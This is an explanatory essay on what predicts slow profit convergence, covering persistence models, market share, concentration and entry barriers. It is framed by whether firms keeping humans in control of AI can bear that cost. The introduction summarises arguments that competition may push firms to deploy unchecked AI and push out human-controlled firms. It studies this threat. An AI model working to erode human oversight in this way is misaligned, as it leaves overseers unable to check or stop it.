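# Industry and firm characteristics that predict slow profit convergence, and what they imply for firms that keep humans in control

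## What slow profit convergence means and how its predictors are estimated

Profit convergence is the drift of firms' profit rates back towards a normal level. In the textbook account, unusually high returns attract competitors, who offer something similar for less until the extra profit is gone, while firms with unusually low returns lose their investors and either recover or close. This is roughly right for many firms, but others stay well above or below the normal level for decades. Since the late 1970s, economists have tried to find out which firm and industry characteristics go with slow or incomplete convergence.

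Their results are relevant to a newer question about companies that let AI systems do much of their work but keep people who approve what the systems do, check it and can stop it (human control, for short). If human control costs more each year than letting the systems act alone, which firms could keep paying for it?

Three theoretical arguments give reason to expect such a cost. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms with strict human oversight would probably fall behind firms that hand over substantial control, perhaps too far behind to compete. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the same pressure in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time, so it becomes rational for an individual firm to deploy systems that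 nobody has checked. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI progress can gradually lower the human share of work inside each firm, but where an industry already consists of machine-only and human-only firms, it can eliminate the human-only firms all at once.

When every firm in a market earns only the normal rate of return, a firm that takes on a cost its rivals don't bear falls below that rate, and its investors have no reason to stay. A firm that earns more than the normal rate year after year can pay that cost out of its excess profit. So it matters how long such profits last and which firms earn them.

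### Abnormal profit

Most studies measure a firm's profit rate as its income after tax divided by its total assets. They compare this with a norm, the average or median profit rate of a group of firms in the same year. Abnormal profit is the gap between the two, and it can be positive or negative. Researchers usually express it as a fraction of the norm. If the norm is 5% and a firm earns 7%, its abnormal profit is 0.4, meaning its profit rate is 40% above the norm. Measuring against each year's norm removes most of the effect of booms and recessions, which affect nearly all firms.

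The choice of norm affects what counts as abnormal profit. *Explaining the persistence of profits* (Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, 2008) uses the mean profit of the 156 large US manufacturers in its sample. *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) uses the median of more than 15,500 companies, because a sample of large firms might earn more as a group than the rest of the economy, and a comparison within the sample would hide this. Dennis Mueller, the economist whose work of 1977 and 1986 started this literature, pointed out that if the average includes monopoly profits, the competitive rate lies below it. A firm with zero abnormal profit therefore earns what its comparison group earns, but it may still have market power.

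### Speed and destination

The standard model is one line long:

abnormal profit this year = α + λ × abnormal profit last year + error

Here α is a firm-specific constant, λ is a number between −1 and 1, and the error represents unexpected events in a single year. The economist Paul Geroski justified this equation by deriving it from two relations. Profits depend on the threat that new firms will enter the market, and that threat depends on last year's profits.

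Without errors, a firm's abnormal profit moves toward a level, p*, that repeats every year once reached. This means p* = α + λp*, so p* = α/(1−λ). Subtracting p* from both sides of the profit equation shows that the firm's distance from p* each year is a fraction λ of its distance the year before. After n years without errors, abnormal profit is therefore p* + λⁿ × (starting profit − p*).

λ describes how fast a firm's profits converge, and p* is the level they converge to. A high λ means slow convergence. A p* of zero means that profits converge fully to the norm, and any other p* means that they settle above or below it. The literature calls λ "short-run persistence" and p* "long-run persistence", but many summaries drop the adjective, which makes the two easy to confuse.

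λ and p* can rank the same firms differently. Suppose two firms both start 10 percentage points above the norm. Firm A has λ = 0.7 and p* = 0, so it loses 30% of its remaining advantage each year and eventually returns to the norm. Firm B has λ = 0.2 and p* = 4, so it loses 80% of the temporary part of its advantage each year, but that part is only 6 points and the other 4 remain.

| Years after the start | Firm A (λ = 0.7, p* = 0) | Firm B (λ = 0.2, p* = 4) |
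|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

Firm A, the slow converger, has the higher abnormal profit for the first two years, but Firm B has the higher profit in every year from the third on. Firm A's abnormal profit after the start adds up to about 23 points over its whole future. Firm B passes that total in its sixth year and goes on adding 4 points a year. Human control would be a yearly cost, so the level that profit converges to matters more than how fast it gets there.

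This also happens in real data. Gschwandtner sorted the firms in each of her samples into three groups by their profit in the first three years. In the 1970–90 sample, the most profitable third started on average 95% above the norm and had a mean λ of 0.01, so almost none of a temporary gap survived into the next year. Yet the level these firms converged to was 43% above the norm, so they lost less than 60% of their initial lead.

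The same characteristic can also raise short-run persistence (λ) and lower the level to which profits converge (p*). Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found this pattern for firms with a high market share. In their abstract, they call the effect of market share on profit persistence negative, but in their results they report that a higher market share raises short-run persistence. Both statements are correct because the first refers to p* and the second to λ. The abstract of the journal version, *Explaining the Persistence of Profits* (Gschwandtner and Cuaresma, 2013), also describes the effect as negative without specifying the measure.

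A high λ can hurt a firm because it slows the return to p* from below as much as from above, so a firm whose profit falls below p* takes longer to recover. λ also enters the formula for p*, so a characteristic that only raises λ increases long-run profit when α is positive and reduces it when α is negative. For example, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves p* from 0.20 to 0.25 if α = 0.1, and from −0.20 to −0.25 if α = −0.1.

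### How large λ is

Published averages of λ range from near zero to above 0.7, and much of that variation comes from differences in method. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2016), in *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns*, estimated λ over moving ten-year windows for 1,860 US firms between 1963 and 2006 and found a mean of 0.35. Estimates from such short series tend to be too low. Goddard and Wilson (1999), in *The persistence of profit*, used simulations to study how their estimators behave and found an average of 0.59, higher than most earlier figures.

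One-year noise lowers λ as well. A write-off or a flood depresses profit for a single year, and the standard equation treats the rebound as convergence. *The persistence of abnormal returns at industry and firm levels* (Bou and Satorra, 2003) separates out this noise by splitting the abnormal profits of 4,931 large Spanish firms into three parts: a permanent part, a temporary part that decays, and shocks (including accounting errors) that last one year. About 26% of the variation between firms was permanent, and 0.72 of the temporary part carried over from one year to the next. Fitting the data required both a permanent and a decaying part, which is good evidence that the speed at which a firm's profit converges is separate from the level it converges to. But the data cover only 1995 to 2000, and six years is a short period for judging whether a difference is permanent.

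Recent European figures for whole sectors look similar. Fabbri, Fiaschi and Ricci (2026), in *The Invisible Hand as an Emergent Property*, calculated average return on equity (profit divided by the owners' capital) for each of 680 sectors, using more than 750,000 firms in 14 EU countries. Between 2018 and 2023, about 78% of a sector's distance from the common level disappeared. At a constant yearly rate, that is a carry-over of about 0.74 a year. This is weak evidence about single firms, because a sector's average can return to the common level while its leading firm keeps its lead. With only two dates to compare, a sector that had an unusual year in 2018 would also look like one that converged.

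One α and one λ may also not be enough to describe a company for half a century. Cable and Gschwandtner (2004), in *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, checked this on 156 US manufacturers. By the standard equation, 73 of them had a p* that differed significantly from zero, 39 above and 34 below. By structural time series analysis, which separates a trend that may bend from cycles and short-lived movements, 108 had not converged. The two methods put only 94 of the 156 firms in the same class.

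The two methods disagreed most about American Home Products, whose abnormal profit rose gently for forty years and then fell sharply in the 1990s. The standard equation weights every year equally, so it projects profits significantly above the norm, whereas the more flexible method puts the company significantly below the norm at the end of the century. An estimated p* projects an average of the past into the future, so it is a forecast only for a firm whose circumstances stay the same.

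### Two-step and direct estimates

In most of the literature, researchers test whether a characteristic such as industry concentration slows convergence in two steps. They first estimate the equation separately for each firm, often on about twenty yearly observations, to get one λ and one p* per firm. They then regress these estimates on the firms' characteristics, each averaged over the period. Gschwandtner weights every firm by the inverse of the standard error of its estimate, so that firms with badly measured persistence count for less.

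The two-step method is simple, but it discards changes over time. If an industry was fragmented in 1950 and concentrated in 1990, the method records one average concentration and one average λ, and the change, which might have been most informative, is lost. There is reason to think that such changes matter. In an earlier article, *Tracing the dynamics of competition*, Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner let λ vary over time in the profit series of more than a hundred US firms, and found ample evidence that it does.

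Their alternative is a direct estimate, a single regression on all firms and all years in which α and λ both depend on characteristics:

abnormal profit this year = (α₀ + α₁x) + (λ₀ + λ₁z) × abnormal profit last year + error

Here x and z are characteristics, and they may be the same one. The coefficient λ₁ on the interaction term, z multiplied by last year's abnormal profit, measures how the characteristic affects the speed of convergence. If λ₀ and λ₁ are both 0.5, a firm with z = 0 keeps half of its temporary gap from one year to the next, and a firm with z = 0.6 keeps 80% of it. The level that profit converges to, p*, is now (α₀ + α₁x)/(1 − λ₀ − λ₁z), so it depends on all the coefficients and can't be reliably inferred from the interaction term alone.

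To compare the two methods, Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner simulated 100 series of 50 observations, with the true λ₁ set at 0.5 and the values of z drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then estimated λ₁ with each method, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

| | Mean estimate (true value 0.5) | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| z fixed for each firm, direct | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.491 to 0.508 |
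| z fixed for each firm, two-step | 0.506 | 0.009 | 0.473 to 0.533 |
| z varies over time, direct | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.495 to 0.504 |
| z varies over time, two-step | 0.491 | 0.214 | −0.122 to 1.225 |

Both methods work when the characteristic never changes. If it changes over time, the two-step estimates have a standard deviation more than 200 times that of the direct estimates (0.214 against 0.001), and some have the wrong sign. Their average is still close to the true value, so the problem is much more imprecision than bias. If an older study's two-step regression shows no significant effect of a characteristic, that is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

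The factor of 200 probably exaggerates the difference in real data, though. If z takes a fresh random value every year, its fifty-year averages are nearly the same across firms, which leaves the second step very little variation to compare. Real market shares and concentration ratios move slowly and differ a lot between firms, so they lie somewhere between the two cases in the simulation. The simulated data also follow exactly the equation that the direct method estimates, and real profits may not.

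The direct method has its own weakness, because a high λ can partly reflect differences in permanent profit, p*, rather than slow convergence. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner first fitted their real data with one λ and one intercept for all firms, and got λ = 0.67. When they used fixed effects to give each firm its own intercept, λ fell to 0.54, because permanent differences in profit no longer looked like slow decay. Their regressions with characteristics have either industry intercepts or none, but no intercept for each firm. So if permanent profits varied more among firms in concentrated industries, the interaction term could show a higher λ for those firms even if their temporary profits faded equally fast. The coefficients of the firm-level characteristics hardly depended on whether industry intercepts were included, which is some reassurance.

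On the real data, the two methods mostly gave effects the same sign, and the two-step results were less often significant. The exception was sales growth, whose effect on λ was negative in the direct estimate and positive in the two-step one.

### The two US studies

Much of the detailed evidence comes from two studies of American manufacturing, and their designs differ enough to matter.

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner started from the 500 largest US manufacturers by sales in 1950 and kept the 156 with a complete profit record up to 1999, the same kind of sample that Cable and Gschwandtner used. This gave them more than 7,000 firm-years for the direct estimates. For each firm they had market share, total assets, sales growth and the volatility of its profit rate. For each industry they had the number of firms, the growth of that number, the value of shipments and the four-firm concentration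 ratio (CR4), which is the percentage of output that the four largest firms produce. The industry figures come from a census taken every five years, and they interpolated linearly for the years between. They left out advertising, research spending, foreign trade and mergers because no data were available for the whole half-century.

They also removed insignificant variables one at a time until only significant ones remained. This is common practice, but it makes the effects of the remaining variables look more certain than they are, because the reported significance isn't adjusted for this selection.

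A more serious limit is that all 156 firms survived the whole fifty years, and fewer than a third of the original 500 did so. Gschwandtner and Hauser describe this survivorship bias as inherent in the entire literature, but think it changes little, citing a comparison by Gschwandtner of survivors and non-survivors. The working-paper version, *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* (Gschwandtner, 2004), compares 85 surviving US companies with 72 that had left the market. The profits of those that left behaved more competitively, but she found significant persistence in both groups. This is a reasonable defence of the average results, but it is less reassuring about which firms can carry an extra cost, because a sample of survivors leaves out the companies that could not carry their costs.

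The other study, Gschwandtner's *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, partly addresses this problem by drawing a new sample for each of four overlapping periods. A firm has to survive about twenty years instead of fifty to be included, and companies founded after 1950, such as Microsoft, can be included.

| Period | Firms | Mean λ | Firms with p* significantly different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
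| 1950–72 | 88 | 0.22 | 68% |
| 1960–80 | 137 | 0.18 | 63% |
| 1970–90 | 101 | 0.02 | 41% |
| 1980–99 | 92 | 0.04 | 48% |

She used the two-step method but refined the first step by letting each firm's profit depend on its profit in up to four earlier years. She used a statistical criterion to choose the number of years, and λ is the sum of the coefficients. For all four periods, she had data on roughly the same characteristics as the 156-firm study. She could add advertising, research spending, exports, imports and mergers only for 1980–99, so the study's results on those five come from 92 firms.

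Gschwandtner attributes the fall in λ to foreign competition, after the US economy opened up in the 1960s and later. That may well explain part of the fall, but profits also became far more erratic. The average standard deviation of a firm's abnormal profit rose from 0.41 in the first period to 2.04 in the last, partly because of mergers. Such swings lower the estimated λ even if competition has not become tougher. She also kept only stationary series, meaning those that fluctuate around a stable level. Her samples therefore exclude the slowest convergers, which would have been the firms whose profits drifted without returning to any level.

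The results also depend on how the half-century is divided. The 2004 version used four periods. It found that firm size, firm growth and industry growth mattered, joined in the last period by concentration, market share and mergers, and that competition had weakened slightly by the end. The journal version, *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the USA* (Gschwandtner, 2012), divided the years from 1950 to 1999 into three periods. It found that competition increased throughout and that the key characteristics were firm size, industry size and industry growth, with risk, advertising and exports in more recent years. Concentration, market share and mergers were no longer among them.

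## Market share and industry concentration

Economists have long expected high profits to last longest in firms with a large share of their market, and in industries with only a few large firms. A firm's market share is its sales divided by the total sales in its market. Concentration is a property of the whole industry, usually measured by the four-firm concentration ratio (CR4), which the two US studies use.

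Two hypothetical industries show how market share differs from concentration. In the first, the four largest firms have 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the market, so their combined share (CR4) is 90%, and the fifth firm has 3%. In the second, the leader has 8% and the next three firms have 4% each, so CR4 is 20%. The leader of the second industry should keep its profits longer than the 3% firm if market share protects profits, but the 3% firm should keep them longer if concentration does.

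Market share and industry concentration are hard to separate in real data because CR4 is the sum of the four largest firms' market shares. A firm with half of its market, for example, must be in an industry with a CR4 of at least 50%. If a regression includes only one of these variables, its estimated effect will therefore include part of the other's.

Market share and concentration also depend on how the market is defined. *Market Definition* (2024) proves that removing firms from a market raises the concentration ratio and the share of every remaining firm. If a firm sells 10 of the 100 units in a market, its share is 10%, but if 50 of the other units belong to a different market, its share is 20%. The two US studies define markets by official industry codes, and Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner suspect that competition is far more localized than these codes suggest.

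### Why a large market share might protect profits

In his 1977 study of 472 large US corporations, Mueller noticed that many of the firms with lasting high profits dominated their markets. Ravenscraft (1982), in *Structure-Profit Relationships at the Line of Business and Industry Level*, lists three possible reasons. Large-share firms may charge more, because their products are better or because they have monopoly power. They may have lower costs, either from economies of scale or because efficient firms grow. They may also be more innovative. In several of these cases, a large share is a sign of the firm's advantage rather than the cause of its profit, because a firm that produces cheaply or sells what people prefer both wins customers and earns more.

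Low costs alone don't explain high profits, though, because competition should pass the savings on to customers. Coate (1983), in *Market Share and Profitability*, asks why five firms with 20% of a market each should be more profitable than twenty firms with 5% each. In both cases, prices should fall until every firm earns a normal return. If the five earn more, they must be avoiding hard competition with each other. A single firm with lower costs than all its main rivals, however, can earn more even at a price that leaves the others with a normal return.

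Coate divided each firm's market share by CR4 to tell these cases apart. If one firm has 40% of a market and three others have 20% each, the leader's relative share is 0.4 and the others' is 0.2. Five equal firms each have a relative share of 0.25, however concentrated their industry is. Relative share measures a firm's lead over its main rivals, so CR4 can be used to measure restraint among them.

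Even a cost advantage may not lead to lasting profits. Mueller (1983), in *The Determinants of Persistent Profits*, a report for the US Federal Trade Commission, considers how one firm could stay more profitable than others that sell the same product. Its rivals might have no access to the resource or technology that lowers its costs, or it might be impossible to bid up the price of that resource. Or the firm might choose not to expand at their expense by cutting its price. It would then keep its margin but leave part of the market to less efficient rivals, so the price that maximizes profit can differ from the one that maximizes market share.

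An advantage with customers may last longer than one in costs. *Concentration and Productivity*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that demand for a firm's products is more persistent than its productivity. In the report's model, firms spend money to build a customer base, and this spending more than doubles the time an early lead in customers takes to disappear. This estimate comes from the calibrated model, so it is less certain than the finding about persistence, which comes directly from the data.

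### Why concentration might protect profits, and why it might not

The argument that concentration keeps prices high goes back to the economist Edward Chamberlin. When an industry has only a few firms, each knows that its rivals will notice a price cut and match it, so cutting gains little and prices stay high without any agreement. When there are hundreds of firms, one firm's price cut has little effect on any single rival, so each firm has a reason to cut. A few large firms may also find it easier to keep newcomers out. On this argument, even the 3% firm in the first invented industry would benefit, because it can sell at the high price its larger rivals maintain.

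The first of two main objections is that established firms may keep prices low to discourage entry. Scherer and Ross therefore concluded in their standard textbook on industrial organization that concentration could go with high profits, low profits, or no visible difference if the two effects cancel out.

Martin (1983), in *Market, Firm, and Economic Performance*, models the pricing decision behind this objection. A firm loses market share each year if it charges more than a limit price, and gains share if it charges less. It picks the single price that maximizes the present value of its future profits. That price is lower when customers leave more readily. It is also lower when demand grows fast, because each point of lost share then means more lost sales later. A firm that discounts the future heavily charges more and accepts the loss of share. In this model, a firm gives up profit today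 to keep its market share. But Martin takes the limit price as given and doesn't model rivals' decisions, so the model doesn't show when a concentrated industry would behave this way.

The second objection is that firms that avoid price cuts can still compete heavily in other ways, such as through advertising or new products. Mueller used this to explain why he found lower profits in more concentrated US industries. If each firm spends its high margin trying to take customers from the others, profits fall even though prices stay high.

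### What the direct estimates show

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner estimated how these characteristics affect the speed of convergence (λ) and the constant in the profit equation (α). Together, λ and α determine the level that profit converges to (p*). The table gives their results from the regression that includes both firm and industry characteristics.

| Change in the characteristic | Change in λ | Change in α |
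|---|---|---|
| CR4 10 points higher | +0.05 | no significant effect |
| Market share 10 points higher | +0.012 | −0.008 |
| 1,000 more firms in the industry | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Concentration has by far the largest effect on λ. A 20-point increase in CR4, about one standard deviation in the sample, raises λ by 0.10. This roughly doubles the share of a temporary profit gap that remains after five years, but the size of that share depends on the starting λ. If λ starts at 0.67, the estimate without any characteristics, the share rises from 14% to about 27%. If λ starts at 0.54, the estimate with an intercept for each firm, the share rises from about 5% to 11%, so little of the gap remains either way.

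The two-step method also gives a positive and significant effect of concentration on λ, but the effect is smaller, at 0.003 per point compared with the direct estimate of 0.005. The direct estimate may be too high because that regression has no separate intercept for each firm.

The number of firms in an industry has a statistically significant effect on λ in the direction that Chamberlin's argument predicts, but the effect is tiny. Moving from the sample median of 655 firms to the mean of about 2,600 lowers λ by only 0.02. A higher value of industry shipments also lowers λ, again by about 0.02 from the median to the mean.

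The effect on p* matters more for a firm with a permanent extra cost. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner describe the effect of concentration on p* as positive, but concentration changes only λ, so this is true only for firms with a positive α. Suppose the norm is 5% and λ rises from 0.67 to 0.77. A firm with α = 0.1 then converges to a profit rate of 7.2% instead of 6.5%, and a firm with α = −0.1 converges to 2.8% instead of 3.5%. With all characteristics at their sample averages, the estimated α is close to zero, so concentration makes almost no difference to a typical firm's long-run profit. If the cost of human control pushed a company's α below zero, the estimates imply that it would settle further below the norm in a concentrated industry than in a fragmented one.

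Market share raises λ but lowers α, so its effect on p* can be positive or negative. Under the formula for p* and the coefficients in the table, a higher share lowers p* when it is below about 0.65 and raises it when it is above that. For a firm that would otherwise settle at a norm of 5%, 20 more percentage points of market share lower the long-run profit rate to about 4.7%. The same increase raises the long-run rate of a firm that would otherwise settle at 10% by about 0.1 percentage points.

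In the paper's other main regression, which gives each industry its own intercept and its own λ, the turning point is about 0.32 instead of 0.65. The conclusion that a high market share goes with lower long-run profit is therefore right for ordinary firms, but it may be wrong for the most profitable ones, which are most able to pay for human control. These turning points depend on the regressions' untested assumption that the same coefficients hold for every firm.

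### The faulty measure of market share

The share results have a bigger problem. The average market share in the sample is 62%, while the average combined share of the four largest firms is 42%, yet one firm can't sell more than the top four in its industry combined. The paper calls this surprising and admits that the measure is poor. The same measure gives even stranger results in the four samples of Gschwandtner's study of twenty-year periods.

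| Period | Mean market share | Median market share | Mean CR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| 1960–80 | 66% | 83% | 42% |
| 1970–90 | 69% | 97% | 36% |
| 1980–99 | 82% | 100% | 31% |

Measured market shares rise in every period while concentration falls. By the last period, half of the companies appear to be the only firm in their industry.

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner think the market share measure reflects diversification. It counts everything a company sells, but the industry's sales cover only the company's main line, so a company active in ten industries looks as if it dominates one. They use this to explain both the higher λ and the lower p*. A diversified company's profits would adjust slowly, because many industries would have to adjust, and many studies find that diversified firms are less profitable.

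Diversification is a plausible explanation but probably an incomplete one. Diversification alone would make some companies' sales larger than their industry's and others' smaller, so a median of exactly 100% would be an odd coincidence. That median would be easy to explain if "industry sales" meant the sales of the sampled companies with the same industry code, because any company that was the only sampled firm in its code would have a share of 100%. According to a footnote, shares may look too high when the sample contains only a few firms from an industry. If this is what happened, the variable mostly measures how many competitors are in the sample, and its coefficients are very weak evidence about market share.

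The faulty measure of market share also weakens the result for concentration. A regression can isolate the effect of concentration only by holding market share constant, which it can't do if the share variable measures something else. The positive coefficient on CR4 could then come partly from firms with a large true share, which are more common in concentrated industries.

Better data come from the Federal Trade Commission, which collected the sales of about 1,000 large US companies in narrow product categories for 1950 and 1972. Mueller used these figures to calculate market shares. The Commission's later Line of Business program divided each company's operations among 275 categories, so a company's paint sales, for example, counted only towards its share of the paint market.

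### When market share and concentration compete

Ravenscraft used the Line of Business data to test market share and concentration in the same regression, covering 3,007 business lines in 257 manufacturing industries. He measured profit as operating income as a percentage of sales in 1975. With a correction for unequal error variances, ten more points of market share went with about 1.6 percentage points more profit, and ten more points of concentration went with 0.3 points less. Both effects were significant. A large share was less of an advantage when the other firms were also large.

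Ravenscraft then combined the business lines into industries, as most earlier studies had done because they lacked data on individual lines. Concentration now had a positive but weakly significant coefficient. He attributes this to concentrated industries having more firms with large shares, which made CR4 a proxy for the missing share variable. This is good evidence that a positive effect of concentration in industry data can arise without restraint among rivals.

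Coate found much the same with his relative share measure, using the average profits of 123 large firms over 1976–78. An increase of 0.1 in relative share was associated with a return on sales about 0.6 percentage points higher, while concentration had no significant effect. Higher profits therefore seem to have come from being ahead of the main rivals rather than from being one of a few large firms. Martin also found a positive effect of market share and no effect of concentration in his own Line of Business regressions.

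The exceptions suggest that the relation differs between industries. Coate cites two studies of food and other agricultural processing companies in which both relative share and concentration raised profits. Ravenscraft found a significant positive relation between concentration and profit in 6 of 20 broad manufacturing groups. He warned that his data came from a recession year and that earlier studies had found a stronger effect of concentration in the stable 1960s. The size of particular rivals may sometimes matter more than overall concentration. He cites work by Kwoka in which industry profits rose with the size of the two largest firms and fell with the size of the third, which would happen if a strong third firm made it harder to keep prices up.

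These three studies explain how much firms earned over one to three years. They don't measure persistence, so their results can't contradict a finding about λ. A characteristic could slow the loss of profits without raising their average level. Mueller's 1983 report is closer to the question because it explains projected long-run profits, the same quantity as p*.

### Concentration and persistence in other studies

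Studies that measure persistence directly give more support to concentration as a predictor, though most of the evidence is weak. In *Persistence of firm-level profitability in Turkey*, Yurtoglu (2004) estimated λ and p* for 172 large manufacturers. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner report that he found significant positive effects of concentration on both. Yet his abstract attributes the differences in permanent profits to firm characteristics rather than industry effects. Concentration may therefore have had a measurable effect while explaining little of why some companies stay more profitable than others.

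In *The Persistence of Profit Differentials in Indian Industry*, Kambhampati (1995) found that profit differentials persisted more in fast-growing industries with high strategic barriers and less in industries the government controlled. Concentration also had a positive effect on persistence, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

Kessides found that the short-run persistence of profits in US industries falls as the number of firms rises. This supports Chamberlin's argument more directly than a result based on CR4 would, because the argument is about how many rivals a firm has to watch. But Kessides used industry averages, which may not change when one firm loses profit to another in the same industry, so the result is mainly evidence about profits that whole industries share.

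Gschwandtner's two-step regressions didn't confirm it for individual firms. The number of firms had no significant effect on λ or p* in any of her four periods. Growth in the number of firms was close to significant in two periods, but with opposite signs. In industries where the number of firms was growing, λ was higher in 1960–80 and lower in 1980–99.

Her results for concentration are also unstable. In the regressions with only industry characteristics, its effect on λ is negative in the first two periods, positive in the last two, and never significant. When she adds variables such as advertising, exports and mergers, the effect becomes strongly significant in 1980–99, but only for λ, not p*. The size of this estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that ten more points of CR4 would raise λ by 2, the full width of its possible range from −1 to 1. At most, the sign is informative.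 In the same regressions, market share has a positive effect on both λ and p*, whereas the 156-firm study found a negative effect on p* using the same share measure. Her study of firms over the very long run also lists concentration among the factors that explain persistence, with a small positive coefficient.

Together, these studies make it likely that concentration modestly affects λ, at least in some countries and periods. The evidence that it raises the level to which profits converge is much weaker.

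### How much more profit a larger share brings

Far more studies examine how market share relates to the level of profit than to its persistence. *When Does Market Share Matter?* (Edeling and Himme, 2018) combined 863 estimates from 89 studies. On average, a 1% increase in market share went with a 0.13% increase in financial performance. These are relative changes, so a firm that goes from 20% to 22% of its market has increased its share by 10% and would expect about 1.3% more profit, or $101.3 million instead of $100 million. The effect of customer relationships was about six times as strong, and the effect of brands about three times.

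The effect of market share on profit varies between markets. It was weaker for service firms than for manufacturers, and for firms that sell to other businesses than for those that sell to consumers. It was also weaker in the United States than in Western Europe and emerging economies, though in Western Europe it has declined over time. These estimates don't measure how long the extra profit lasts, but they suggest that a firm can't expect to cover a large new cost just by gaining a few points of market share.

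In *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit*, Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego (2022) tried to find out where the extra profit comes from. They followed 244 US firms from 2000 to 2013 and compared each firm's market share in one year with its profit in the next. They defined a firm's market as the firm and up to 50 others whose annual reports described similar businesses. Unlike fixed industry codes, this lets a firm's competitors change as its products do. A 1% larger share was associated with 0.14% more profit, almost the same as in the meta-analysis.

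The study then measured three possible links between share and profit: market power, the quality that customers perceive, and operating efficiency. Together they accounted for 77% of the effect. Of that 77%, 63% ran through market power, 34% through perceived quality and only 3% through efficiency. This is at odds with the view that a large share mainly reflects low costs, but two design choices favour market power. The study controlled for firm size, which removes savings that come from being large in absolute terms. It also measured market power as the profit that remains after accounting for a firm's variable costs, relative to its industry. A variable built from profit is bound to predict profit well, so the 63% is probably too high.

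Market share was negatively related to profit for niche firms and for firms that "bought" their share. It predicted profit when measured by revenue but not when measured by units sold. This fits the idea that a large share is useful when it reflects what customers are willing to pay.

### Recent evidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 measures how long leading firms keep their positions, but doesn't estimate the effect of CR4 on λ. *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* (Frank and Gao, 2025) studies listed US firms from 1971 to 2022, a period in which other researchers have reported rising concentration. If concentration strongly slowed convergence, leading firms should have become harder to dislodge, but about 30% of the firms in the top fifth left it within five years in both earlier and recent decades. High profit was also much less persistent than large size. This is some evidence against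 a strong effect of concentration, though other changes may have offset such an effect, and a firm can lose much of its profit without leaving the top fifth.

*Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 European countries between 2000 and 2019. It defined industries more narrowly than usual, accounted for the geographic reach of competition, and linked firms in the same business group, which addresses some of the problems with industry codes. Market leaders' positions remained about as contestable as before, with some signs of declining dynamism. These results concern which firms lead a market, and a leader can keep its rank while its profits fall.

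Competition looks weaker in Finnish data. Markkanen (2026), in *Persistence of Market Power*, found that firms tended to keep their position in the ranking of markups (the amount by which price exceeds cost), especially at the top. High-markup firms also gained market share from low-markup ones, and the entry of new firms didn't reduce an industry's markups. Markkanen sees two possible explanations, both consistent with the data: more productive firms may be growing at the expense of weaker ones, or strong established firms may face too little competition to push their markups down.

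## Barriers to entry and to imitation

High profits fall back to the norm only if new entrants or existing rivals compete them away. Different obstacles hold back each group.

### What counts as an entry barrier

An entry barrier is a cost or rule that a newcomer faces and an established firm does not. Dickinson and Sommers (2008) point out in *Do Competitive Advantages Lead to Higher Future Rates of Return?* that economists have never agreed on one definition. Joe Bain, who made the subject central to industrial economics in 1956, counted any advantage that lets established firms keep earning high profits without attracting newcomers. George Stigler's narrower 1968 definition covers only cost advantages.

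Bain's and Stigler's definitions can give different answers for the same factory. Suppose anyone who wants to make cement needs a plant that costs $200 million. For Bain, this is a barrier if cement makers earn high profits and nobody joins them. For Stigler it isn't, because the established firms had to buy the same plant. Under the definition used here, it is a barrier if the money can't be recovered. If the plant has no resale value, an established firm can ignore the $200 million when it decides whether to stay, but a newcomer has to count it when deciding whether to enter.

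Economies of scale are the most familiar barrier to entry. If a service costs $10 million a year to run however many people use it, a firm with a million customers pays $10 for each of them and a newcomer with 100,000 pays $100. The newcomer could outgrow this disadvantage within months if customers moved quickly to a better offer. In a model by the economist Dessein, customers move slowly, so firms with a fixed running cost have to build up their customers over years, and a newcomer loses money for most of that time. Markets with higher fixed costs have higher long-run profits in the model but are still less attractive to enter. The exception is a market where firms can also invest in quality, because an early entrant can pull ahead by improving its product and keep the lead.

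Capital requirements are a less certain barrier. A large investment deters newcomers if they can't borrow on the terms that established firms get, or if they couldn't recover the money after failing, because a half-built tunnel, unlike an aircraft, can't be resold. Established firms can also deter entry by building more capacity than they need, so that a newcomer expects a glut. But the glut may occur even if nobody enters. Firms with expensive idle plants have a strong incentive to cut prices, so heavy investment can lower the profits it was supposed to protect.

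A government can close an industry to new firms completely, as when it issues a fixed number of licences, or it can make entry slower and more expensive through registration and fees. Established firms can also threaten to retaliate against new entrants with a price war or a lawsuit. Such a threat works only if they can afford to carry it out, which is why some researchers treat a large cash reserve or unused borrowing capacity as a barrier.

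### Why a closed industry can still copy its leader

An imitation barrier is anything that stops existing rivals from copying a successful firm in their industry. It may be a patent, a site nobody else can have or a manager nobody else can hire. Sometimes the barrier is ignorance. If even the successful firm doesn't know why it does better, its rivals don't know what to copy. Some writers add mobility barriers, which keep a firm in one part of an industry from moving into another. For example, a mobility barrier might keep a maker of supermarket own-brand biscuits from selling under its own name.

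Suppose a government has licensed five ferry companies and will license no more. The normal profit rate across the economy is 6%. Four of the companies earn 10%, because no newcomer can undercut them. The fifth earns 20%, because it has found a way to use much less fuel. The licences protect the 4 points above the norm that all five earn. They do not protect the leader's other 10 points, which disappear as soon as the other four learn how it saves fuel. If the two parts simply add up, the leader's long-run profit rate depends on barriers to both entry and imitation.

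| | Rivals can copy the leader | Rivals can't copy the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Industry closed to newcomers | 10% | 20% |
| Industry open to newcomers | 6% | 16% |

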